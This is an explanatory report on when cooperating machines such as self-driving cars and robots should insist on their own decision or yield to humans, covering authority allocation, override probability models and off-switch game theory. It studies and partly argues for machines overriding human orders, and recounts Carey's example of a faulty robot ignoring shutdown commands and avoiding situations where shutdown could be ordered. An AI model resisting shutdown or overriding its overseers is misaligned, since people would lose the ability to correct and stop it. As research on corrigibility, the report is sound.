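# When a cooperating machine should insist on its own decision and when it should yield to the human

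## What it means for a machine to insist or yield

In human-machine cooperation, a person and an automated system pursue the same task, and each can affect what the other does. Engineers build such systems for cars, factories, surgery and remotely operated robots. Most existing systems join the two partners physically, through a steering wheel or a joystick, and the design problem is how to combine their forces. A different problem arises when the machine can also choose what to do next, because the person and the machine may make different choices that are both reasonable.

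*Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022) describes a driving simulator built around such disagreements. The simulated car steers itself through a grid of streets, and before each junction the driver and the car have a few seconds to settle on left, right or straight on. In one scene, the car's software selects left and the driver selects straight on. The software has traffic data for the whole route, but its data on the junction ahead may be wrong. The driver sees that junction correctly but cannot see the traffic beyond it.

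Neither the driver nor the software can work out the better route alone. Suppose one vehicle is blocking the street to the left, which the software has missed, and another is blocking the road some way past the junction, where the driver can't see. Call the delay on the left *y* and the delay straight ahead *x*, and let the two routes otherwise take equally long. Going straight is better by *y* seconds on the driver's information, and turning left is better by *x* seconds on the software's. Left is actually better only if *x* is larger than *y*. A truck in Rothfuß's simulator causes a delay of 29 seconds and a van about 7, so the software's choice is right with a truck ahead and a van on the left, and the driver's is right if the vehicles are swapped. Comparing how strongly each side prefers its option would settle the matter. Rothfuß hopes that a short exchange of proposals can convey the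 strength of these preferences even when there is no time to hand over the traffic data itself.

### The terms

A *decision conflict* is a situation in which the person and the machine prefer different actions and only one of the actions can happen. The machine *insists* if it keeps to its own choice after the person has shown a different one, whether for a few seconds or to the end. It *yields* if it accepts the person's choice although its own assessment still favours another. If, for example, the driver's tap on "straight on" triggers a second sensor check and the check finds the truck, the software's assessment has changed and the conflict ends without anyone yielding.

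An *override* occurs when one partner's action takes effect against the other's current command. A machine can insist without overriding the human. For example, a car that spends six seconds proposing to go left and then drives straight on has insisted and then yielded.

Three more terms describe what each partner brings to the conflict. *Authority* is the right to have one's decision take effect. *Ability* is the means and skill to perceive the situation, choose well and act in time. *Responsibility* is the duty to make the right decision and the blame for making a wrong one. People tend to confuse the three because we usually give authority to whoever knows best and blame whoever had it. In the car, they don't always go together. The driver and the software each have part of the ability at a junction, and their shares change from one junction to the next, but authority mostly stays the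 same. Rothfuß notes that the law usually gives it to the human, with a few exceptions such as electronic stability control, which corrects a skid without asking the driver.

A sensible rule for matching ability, authority and responsibility is that no one should be responsible for more than they had the authority to control, or have authority to control more than they are able to. The obvious violation is a driver who takes all the blame when the car did all the driving. Engineers sometimes break the rule knowingly. In HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles, the car could begin an emergency manoeuvre when the driver had no time to react, but the driver kept the right to cancel it. The driver's authority exceeded the driver's ability at that moment. The engineers accepted this because the liability rules of the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

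### Who has the last word

The possible designs lie roughly on a line. At one end is a leader-follower design in which the human leads, so the car may propose turning left but the driver decides. At the other end the car leads, and it turns left even if the driver objects. In the middle is the equal-authority design, in which both may propose, insist and yield. Rothfuß and other researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology call this design "emancipated".

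An equal-authority design needs a *deadline default*, a rule that fixes whose choice takes effect when time runs out, because the car reaches the junction whether or not the human and the machine have agreed. Rothfuß built two such cars for the simulator. One gave way to the human at the deadline, and the other took its own turn. Authority in these designs is therefore equal only during the bargaining before the deadline.

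Authority can also shift between the person and the machine as circumstances change, and it matters what triggers the shift. In many of the designs that Rothfuß surveys, the machine gains the lead while its choice matches the person's and gives it up as soon as the person objects. Such a machine may work well for lifting a table together, but in a decision conflict the human leads. In other designs, the machine's own assessment of the situation triggers the shift. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, call this machine-initiated trading of authority and distinguish two strengths of it for a driver who is about to steer into an occupied lane. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens, but the driver can override the resistance by pushing harder. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while.

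Authority can also depend on the reason for the disagreement, so the same household robot can insist on one decision and yield on another. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, sort a machine's refusals by reason and ask which ones a user may overrule. The user may overrule a refusal that protects only the user. The user may also overrule one based on law or ethics, provided they understand the violation and accept liability for it. They may not overrule a refusal that protects bystanders. A refusal that protects the machine or its work schedule gives way in an emergency.

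### Two hands on the wheel, or two ways to turn

Not every disagreement with a machine is a decision conflict. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, review systems in which a driver and an automatic controller steer at the same moment. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

*u*ₛ = *λu*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*u*꜀

Here *u*ₕ is the driver's steering input, *u*꜀ is the controller's, and *u*ₛ is what the vehicle receives. The weight *λ* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the driver steers alone, and at 0 the controller does. If the driver steers 2 degrees to the right, the controller steers 6 degrees to the right, and *λ* is one half, the vehicle receives 4 degrees, halfway between the two inputs. The driver and controller can therefore share authority over the vehicle's movement in different proportions, which designers can fix in advance or vary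 with the driver's state.

No value of *λ* helps at the junction, because a path halfway between left and straight on leads into the corner of a building. The partners have to choose one or the other, so the useful quantities are how long each holds out and who prevails. Rothfuß places the two kinds of conflict on different levels of a task. The partners first break the task into possible manoeuvres, then decide on one, then plan a path for it, then steer. Weighted steering belongs to the last step, while the dispute over left and straight on arises at the second.

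The levels are connected. When a driver and a car favour different sides of an obstacle, they disagree about a decision, but the driver feels the disagreement as force on the wheel. In an earlier experiment from the same research, two people held steering wheels that transmitted each other's forces, and they generally resolved conflicts over evasive manoeuvres through the wheels. But force carries little information, and the partner has to guess what a push means. Rothfuß instead gave the driver and the car a touchscreen and a head-up display, so that both could indicate the manoeuvre they preferred.

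### The case for deferring and the case for acting

The established position in this field is that the human has the final say. Much of the thinking behind it came from aviation. Billings's *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) set out a concept and guidelines for NASA. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the principle in its usual form: "the human must have final authority over the automation." The reason for it is that we hold the human operator responsible for the safety of the whole system, so the operator should be in command of it.

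Slavkovik and colleagues add that autonomous machines are sometimes wrong, so a design that never lets people overrule a refusal is irresponsible "at least in some situations". Rothfuß gives the example of a car whose blocked sensors miss what the driver can plainly see. The person's experience of the task is another reason to yield. Wang and colleagues say one merit of continuous shared steering is that drivers can enjoy driving while they stay in control, and Rothfuß lists acceptance, along with simplicity and liability, among the main reasons engineers put the human in the lead.

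Inagaki and Sheridan think the principle holds only in some contexts. A person can give a wrong command after failing to notice something, misreading what they noticed, or not foreseeing what follows from it. Even a person who gets all three right can run out of time. Inagaki and Sheridan use a probability model to support their view that a capable machine sometimes should not "sit back" on the assumption that the human must have some good reason. They also use the accountability argument against the principle. If an accident left the operator almost no time to act, it may be unwise to blame the operator merely for having held all the authority, since formal authority doesn't make a person able to use it.

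The second argument for acting is that the machine may have information the person lacks. Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level*, point to radar and networked cars, which reveal traffic far beyond the driver's view, and to infrared sensors for firefighters in powered exoskeletons. They argue that the machine should propose an action rather than just show the data and leave the decision to the person, because a driver with seconds to spare can't absorb the raw data and needs an interpretation. A proposal, they argue, is the most condensed interpretation available. This seems right for the junction, but the argument is weaker when the person has minutes to decide or needs only a single fact ("truck on the left").

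Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the guide dog as the model of a partner that should insist. Handlers depend on the dog to obey, but trainers also teach it to refuse a command to step in front of a car. Mirsky wants artificial teammates to have the same capacity. Such a machine would keep track of standing goals such as the handler's safety, interpret the current command, infer the plan behind it, and check that plan against the goals. Only then would it mediate, perhaps by asking a question or suggesting another route before overriding the command. Mirsky argues that designers should keep ultimate control over the thresholds at which a machine acts on its own, and that research should begin with cases where the machine and the person fully share their objectives. Mirsky also concedes that a refusal that goes against the person's intuition may erode trust even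 when it turns out well.

The two camps disagree mainly over particular cases, since hardly anyone here defends a machine that always obeys or one that nobody can overrule. Slavkovik and colleagues also use the guide dog example, with a robot dog whose blind owner says "go" while a driver runs a red light. They give two answers on whether the owner may overrule the dog's refusal. When they sort their examples, they put the dog among the cases of direct serious harm, in which the human should have no power to force compliance. In their table of reasons for refusal, however, danger to the user is something the user may overrule. Adults may take risks with their own lives, but this owner hasn't chosen the risk, because the owner doesn't know about the car. An override by someone who lacks the relevant fact is a poor expression of that person's will, which gives the machine a reason to keep refusing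 at least until it has passed the fact on.

Insisting seems easier to justify when it protects bystanders, because they never agreed to the risk the user is taking. But a rule that the user cannot appeal still depends on the machine judging correctly that a bystander is in danger. If the machine is wrong, the user has no way to correct the error.

### Switching off, and what to measure

None of these designs takes away the off switch. Rothfuß states that even when a machine has equal authority, people must still be able to switch it off. Switching it off ends the cooperation and all the help the machine would have given later, whereas winning a disagreement settles one choice while the machine keeps working. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel might be able to shut it down but have no way to make it go straight on. The power to stop a machine therefore doesn't determine whose choice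 of turn it should follow, and a machine that insists for six seconds on going left is not resisting human control in the larger sense, because people can still switch it off.

This report compares insisting and yielding on three outcomes. *Performance* is how well the pair does the task together, which Rothfuß measured as the extra travel time compared with the best possible route. *Perceived reliability* is how dependable the person judges the machine to be, which may differ from how often it is right. The *sense of control*, which psychologists also call the sense of agency, is the person's experience of causing and steering what happens.

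One of these can improve while another gets worse. If a car correctly insists on turning left, it saves time, but the driver may still feel like a passenger. Yielding at every junction keeps the driver in charge but gives them few chances to find out that the car's traffic data were good. Researchers rarely measure all three at once. Rothfuß's main comparison used four questionnaire items, which covered how satisfying, reliable, intuitive and transparent the cooperation was, but not whether the driver felt in control.

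## Probability models: when a machine should overrule a person

Inagaki and Sheridan based their argument for machine authority on two driving situations. In case α, the driver fails to take a needed action. The car ahead brakes hard, but the driver is distracted and doesn't brake. In case β, the driver takes a wrong action, such as starting to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. In both cases the computer can either warn the driver or act, by applying the brakes in case α or stopping the lane change in case β.

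If the computer were always right, it would be almost obvious that it should act itself rather than warn the driver, because drivers sometimes ignore warnings and always need time to respond to them. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore model a computer that can misjudge both the traffic and the driver.

### A driver who fails to brake

In their notation, plain letters stand for the truth and letters in quotation marks for the computer's judgement. The traffic is unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is acting (A) or not acting (NA). So P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises unsafe traffic as unsafe, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it mistakes safe traffic for unsafe. The computer first judges the traffic and, if it judges it unsafe, checks whether the driver is braking. It steps in if it detects no braking.

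A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises the danger, notices that the driver isn't braking, and gets the driver to initiate the action (IA):

Pw(accident prevention | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

Automatic braking doesn't need the driver's response, so the last factor disappears:

Pa(accident prevention | U, NA) = P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to brake. Automatic braking then prevents about 94% of the accidents. If drivers respond in time to 80% of warnings, warnings prevent about 75%. Inagaki and Sheridan give no numbers, but in this comparison warnings can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking, because multiplying by a probability never makes a number larger.

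On a safe road, the probability of a mistaken intervention is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA) for both designs. But a mistake is more dangerous with automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The computer can reduce these errors by collecting data for longer before it judges. The delay hurts warnings more, since a late warning leaves the driver less time to react.

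### Resisting and blocking

In case β the computer works in the reverse order. It first detects that the driver is about to change lanes, perhaps from glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear. If it isn't, the car either resists the driver's steering (soft protection, *sp*) or blocks it (hard protection, *hp*). The chances of preventing an accident are:

Php(accident prevention | A, U) = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

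Psp(accident prevention | A, U) = Php(accident prevention | A, U) × P(BO|soft protection)

BO means that the driver breaks off the lane change. Blocking prevents at least as many of these accidents as resisting, whatever values the probabilities take. When the lane is clear, both designs have the same probability of interfering wrongly, P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). The driver can then overpower a car that resists, but cannot change lanes in a car that blocks.

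That loss can be fatal. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"), imagines a full fuel tanker braking suddenly, too close for the car behind to stop. The driver swerves right, but the computer correctly detects a car approaching in that lane and blocks the steering, so the driver hits the tanker. In the 2012 model, however, a lane change is either safe or unsafe, and staying in the lane carries no danger.

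Inagaki recommends resisting a lane change rather than blocking it, because the computer can't determine whether the driver has missed the other car, has judged it far enough away, or is swerving to avoid something worse. Some mistaken drivers will still push through the resistance and crash. Blocking suits errors such as pressing the accelerator hard in a car park while meaning to brake, because the machine can infer that the driver doesn't intend to accelerate.

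*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) compared the two designs with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each design was tested in 48 dangerous events of a kind it could detect and 48 that included a hazard it could not. With detectable hazards, the car that resisted had six side crashes and one rear-end crash, while the car that blocked had no side crashes and three rear-end crashes. The undetectable hazards included a car ahead that stopped suddenly just after the system had intervened because of a motorbike in the next lane. With these, rear-end crashes rose to 9 in the car that resisted and 20 in the car that blocked, while side crashes were similar at 23 and 20.

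In total, blocking prevented four crashes in the first set of events and caused eight more in the second. If every crash counts the same, blocking is better only when fewer than a third of dangerous events involve something the system can't detect. The counts are too small to treat that threshold as exact, but a designer would need to know the threshold before choosing to block.

One compromise is to block only when the driver can't see the hazard. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (2021), Muslim and Itoh tested a car that took over the steering if another vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise stiffened the wheel. Their 42 drivers crashed in 77 of 168 hazardous manoeuvres without the system and in 26 when they first used it. After two rounds of training the figure fell to 8 and then to 0. Practice may explain part of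 the improvement. The experiment didn't test a car that only resisted or only blocked, so the results don't show whether switching between them is better than either alone.

### How sure the machine must be

If we count only the accidents that blocking prevents, blocking always looks justified. We also need to know how often the person is wrong and how much harm each mistake does. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) sets out an expected-value test that uses the miss and false-alarm rates of both the human and the machine, the prior probability of a failure, and the harm or benefit of each outcome.

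A simple version is enough for a decision conflict. Let *p* be the probability that the person is wrong, given everything the machine knows. Overriding a correct person costs *a*, and letting a mistaken person proceed costs *b*. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − *p*)*a*, and the expected cost of yielding is *pb*. The machine should therefore insist when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 10 and *b* = 90, the threshold is 0.10. The machine should overrule a person who is probably right if the chance that they are wrong is above 10%, because yielding to a person who is wrong is nine times as harmful as overruling one who is right. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50.

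Even with a low threshold, a machine may often have to yield, because rare errors are hard to detect reliably. Suppose drivers make one error per 1,000 cases, and a detector catches 99% of these errors but gives a false alarm in 1% of the cases where the driver is right. In 100,000 cases, the detector catches 99 of the 100 errors and raises false alarms for 999 of the 99,900 correct actions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the probability that the driver is wrong after an alarm is about 9%. This is below the threshold, so the machine should still yield. Blocking at every alarm would lose 9,990 through false interventions and save only 8,910.

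*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false-positive rate will mostly be wrong. The example is also close to the threshold at which the machine should insist. If the detector had half as many false alarms, or if drivers made two errors per 1,000 cases, the probability would rise to about 17% and the machine should insist.

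A car that yields at 9% can still intervene in gentler ways. We can include these in the same calculation by asking how many mistaken drivers each one stops and how much harm it does to a driver who was right. The figures in the second and third columns below are invented for illustration, and *b* is still 90.

| What the car does | Cost if the driver was right | Mistaken drivers who stop | Best choice when the chance that the driver is wrong is |
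|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% | below 2% |
| Warns | 1 | 50% | 2% to 7% |
| Resists | 3 | 80% | 7% to 28% |
| Blocks | 10 | 100% | above 28% |

An alarm that is right 9% of the time justifies stiffening the wheel but not blocking. The threshold for blocking has also risen from 10% to 28%, because the alternative is a stiff wheel that already stops most mistaken drivers. Blocking stops the remaining 20%, which reduces the average loss per mistaken driver by 18, but it adds 7 to the loss per correct driver. It therefore breaks even when the alarm is right 7/(7 + 18), or 28%, of the time. The case for blocking is weaker when the gentler options work well.

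The consequences of an error can also change within seconds. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, analyses an engine-failure alert during an aircraft's takeoff run. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed, V1, and otherwise to continue. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise the alert, interpret it and begin to stop. In the model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and the harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that the pilot should have authority well below V1, while the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the situation.

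Under the same model, the pilot could stay in charge throughout only if the display read "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", which requires opposite responses before and after V1. However, Inagaki reports that in experiments with Takae and Moray, a better display alone didn't make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

### Whose costs, and which probabilities?

Someone has to choose *a* and *b*, and people disagree about them. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical tests, describes how to infer such costs from a person's choices. A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a driver who wants the car to block only above 25% treats a missed error as three times as bad as a wrongful block. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*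 (2026) applies the same kind of threshold to the allocation of donor kidneys. The seven cost ratios it tries give thresholds from 10% to 91%, so the choice of costs can easily matter more than a modest improvement in the detector.

Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that any single alarm threshold can satisfy drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk. They add that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers. Letting each driver choose the threshold would help with the differences between drivers, but part of *b* falls on people in the next lane, who have no say in that choice.

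The probabilities are no easier to estimate. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, ask whether the human should have the final decision if the machine is more reliable. In the study they report, people identified objects in road traffic under time pressure. Those working alone were wrong about 22% of the time. The error rate was about 20% when an AI marked the objects first and a person checked them, and about 30% when the person judged first and the AI then prompted a second look at any discrepancy. (A summary table in the article swaps the last two figures.) Söffker and Shyshova give an error rate of 11.3% for the AI alone, and they conclude that the most reliable arrangement conflicts with the moral and legal case for letting a human make the final decision.

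The 11.3% is one minus the AI's mean average precision, a standard score for object-detection software, so it can't be compared with the other figures, which count wrong answers. The AI's error rate appears higher in the article's own counts. Of 3,390 answers in the AI-first arrangement, people correctly changed 496 of the AI's markings and wrongly agreed with 295. If the labels mean what they seem to, the AI was wrong at least 23% of the time. In the human-first arrangement, the article lists 743 answers as corrected by the AI, and 574 of those corrections were wrong. The question of authority comes up only when a person and a machine disagree, and the machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right in those cases.

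The error rate may also depend on the design. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, reports that Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if a car performed every safety action for them. The machine's presence would then raise *p*. Inagaki doubts that this applies to emergency braking, which lasts a few seconds and leaves the driver no time for anything else. The worry seems more serious for systems that work throughout a journey, because drivers gain something by relying on them.

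### When both rely on the same sensor

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the computer's judgement of the traffic and its judgement of the driver fail independently, so they multiply the probabilities. A fault that affects both judgements breaks that assumption. If each gives a false alarm in 1% of cases, independent false alarms coincide once in 10,000 cases. A power fault that causes both false alarms once in 1,000 cases makes them coincide at least ten times as often.

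The same mistake can make a machine far too confident. In the earlier example, the chance that the driver was wrong was 9% after one alarm. A second alarm from an equally good, independent detector would raise it to about 91%, well above any threshold in the table. But if both detectors read the same faulty sensor, the second alarm adds no information and the chance stays at 9%.

When the driver also depends on that sensor, the driver and the car may make the same mistake and agree, so a rule about who prevails cannot help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI's information as new even when it overlaps with their own. If the overlap is severe, the assisted person cannot outperform both the person alone and the AI alone, whatever the AI's ability. This weakens the case for keeping a human as a check on the machine, unless the human has a separate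 source of information, such as a view through the windscreen.

### Responsibility after an override

An expected-cost rule gives authority to whichever partner is likely to do less damage, but the law may still hold the human responsible. Inagaki and Sheridan quote the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". They conclude that if the human must always be in control, automatic intervention is not permissible, even if it prevents accidents. Aviation has a similar mismatch. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, explains in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) that under US rules a pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome.

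Resisting fits these rules better than blocking, since the driver can still override the resistance. But a driver who does so hasn't always knowingly accepted the risk, because a second or two may be too short to find out why the wheel stiffened.

With blocking, the driver cannot correct a false alarm, so it makes little sense to hold the driver responsible for one. The people who chose the costs, the alarm threshold and the sensors decided in advance which drivers the car would overrule. Söffker and Shyshova make the related point that people shape AI decisions in general by setting the criteria and training the system, even if nobody intervenes at the moment of choice. Responsibility for a wrongful block should therefore fall mainly on the manufacturer, and on any regulator that required the system to work that way.

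## Models of obedience: when a machine unsure of the person's goal should follow orders

The cars in the previous section were unsure about facts, such as whether the next lane was free, but the driver clearly wanted to avoid a crash. Often, though, a machine is unsure what the person wants. A driver who taps "straight on" may have misjudged the traffic, or may like the road along the river. Because the order is evidence about the driver's preferences, a machine that tries to serve those preferences has a reason to obey even if no rule tells it to.

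### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this reason with a robot considering a single action. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how good the action would be for them. It can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The game fits any veto over a single action, such as vetoing a car's proposal to turn left.

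Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. A person who always decides correctly would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs with probability *e*, some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do:

Value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

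Deferring is worth 5 if the person errs 10% of the time and 1 if they err 50% of the time. It beats acting when the person's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's preferred action is bad. When both mistakes are equally bad, the robot should therefore defer to anyone less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 95% sure of its action should defer only to people who err less than 5% of the time. The threshold from the previous section gives the same answer if the robot waits, receives the order to stop and then considers ignoring it.

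Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is perfectly rational, deferring to the human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the human's choices following their real interests. If the human pressed the off switch at random, the press would carry no information about those interests, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

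Most people are somewhere between a toddler and a perfect judge. One common model makes errors rarer when more is at stake. The human allows an action of value *U* with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

where a larger *β* means a more erratic human. With *β* = 5, the human makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when 1 point is. In the example above, the robot should then defer over the 10 points but act on its own if the stakes fall to 1.

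For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the advantage of deferring over the best alternative:

Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the value of the action. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they came at random.

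A designer could make a robot more deferential by making it less sure of itself, but a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced the value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Overconfidence is a danger too, and some common learning methods produce it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, simulated robots that learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred in 1,000 runs. They conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also equate not deferring with disabling the off switch, which is a strong reading because their robot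 could decline to defer by doing nothing.

Deferring also makes sense only if the interruption loses little. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out that the original result assumes a single round, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty. Small changes to these assumptions can produce a robot that doesn't defer. In the worked example, even a perfect judge isn't worth consulting if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than 4. Interrupting a car as it approaches a junction can easily cause a loss that large.

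Uncertainty also does not guarantee that a robot will have reason to accept correction. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn our actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might have reason to disable the off switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide.

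### Obeying the order or the preference behind it

The off-switch game ends after one decision, but a machine that works with the same person for months can learn from earlier orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action at every step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out. Each action has features, such as travel time and cost. The person's preferences are the weights they give these features, and only the person knows them. The paper measures the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the average value it adds compared with following every order.

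Suppose a driver orders a robot each morning to take either a cheap road or a fast toll road. The robot starts with even odds that the driver is thrifty or in a hurry. Drivers order the road that suits them 80% of the time, so each order changes the robot's odds by a factor of four. After four orders for the cheap road and one for the toll road, the odds are 64 to 1 that the driver is thrifty. The robot therefore treats the toll-road order as a mistake and takes the cheap road. A robot that always obeys takes the right road on 80% of mornings, while one that learns in this way gets close to 100%.

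Milli and colleagues proved that, in general, a robot that picks the best action given everything it has learned from the person's orders does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, its rate of obedience falls towards the share of the person's orders that are right, which is 80% for this driver. Erratic people eventually gain the most from such a robot, but they wait longest because their orders are weaker evidence.

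How much the robot obeys early on depends on how it learns. Suppose market research shows that 95% of drivers are thrifty, and a new customer's first order is to take the toll road. A robot that combines the research with the order calculates an 83% chance that this driver is thrifty, so it refuses. A robot that uses *maximum likelihood* ignores the research, picks the preferences that make the order most probable, and takes the toll road. Milli and colleagues proved that if any preference-inferring robot in their model would follow a person's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. Misjudging how error-prone the person is also doesn't change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions, though it may change those of a robot that uses prior beliefs. But the maximum-likelihood robot is less accurate in this example, because if the market research is right, refusing the order is correct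 83% of the time.

### When the machine's model leaves something out

These gains depend on the robot having the right model of the driver. A different driver might never make mistakes, taking the cheap road on ordinary days and the toll road on the one day in five with a hospital appointment. The orders look the same as before, four for the cheap road to every one for the toll road. A robot whose model leaves out appointments infers that the driver is thrifty and careless, and it overrules every request for the toll road. It is right on 80% of mornings but wrong on the days when being late matters most, while a robot that always obeyed would be right every morning.

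Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions. Robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than those that always obeyed. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few.

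They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in the simulation). For each order, it looks for the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to do what the person asked. If they often would not, no preferences in the model fit the person well, and the robot obeys from then on. This test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others.

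The test would not catch the hospital appointments, though, because it detects only orders that no preferences in the model can explain. Each of the driver's orders makes sense on its own, since the cheap road suits a thrifty driver and the toll road suits a hurried one.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives another case that the test misses. A robot's software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. While the person keeps choosing the better one, the robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. It then takes over and performs the worse action every time. If the better action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

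Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action even if the human orders it to shut down, because it calculates that shutting down would forfeit a large gain. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other games can't make up for this loss, so the human would do better not to use the robot. The robot is still uncertain about the human's preferences, as the off-switch game requires, but it treats the faulty part of its software as certainly correct.

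If the robot must obey shutdown orders regardless of its calculations, the human can expect to earn 0.9 instead of making a loss. Even then, a faulty robot will avoid situations in which the human can order a shutdown, if it is able to. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it works properly. If the reward merely compensates it for stopping, even a trivial benefit from avoiding those situations brings the problem back.

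*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the disagreement as being over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's model is right, while Carey's examples assume that it is wrong, so both are correct. They disagree less in practice, since Milli and colleagues also want robots to "err on the side of obedience" for now. But Carey has the better argument about shutdown. People need a shutdown button most when the rest of the system has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having the right preferences, prior beliefs and list of actions. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers can verify.

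A car with such a module could still question an order to take the toll road. Engineers can test a single stop command thoroughly, whereas the choice of road depends on all the preferences the car is trying to learn.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that even a perfectly rational human may then be better off with a machine that sometimes acts without asking. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

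| Human's system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best rule is to approve only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only when the code is new. This earns 1.75, because old code does little harm on the wrong system, while new code crashes it. The human can also tell whether the code is old or new by whether the assistant asks for approval.

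The pair would do better still if the assistant could send one word, "old" or "new", and then wait. The human would approve only the two matching combinations, and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues proved that, in general, a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. This supports the first section's conclusion that the guide dog had reason to refuse at least until its owner knew about the car.

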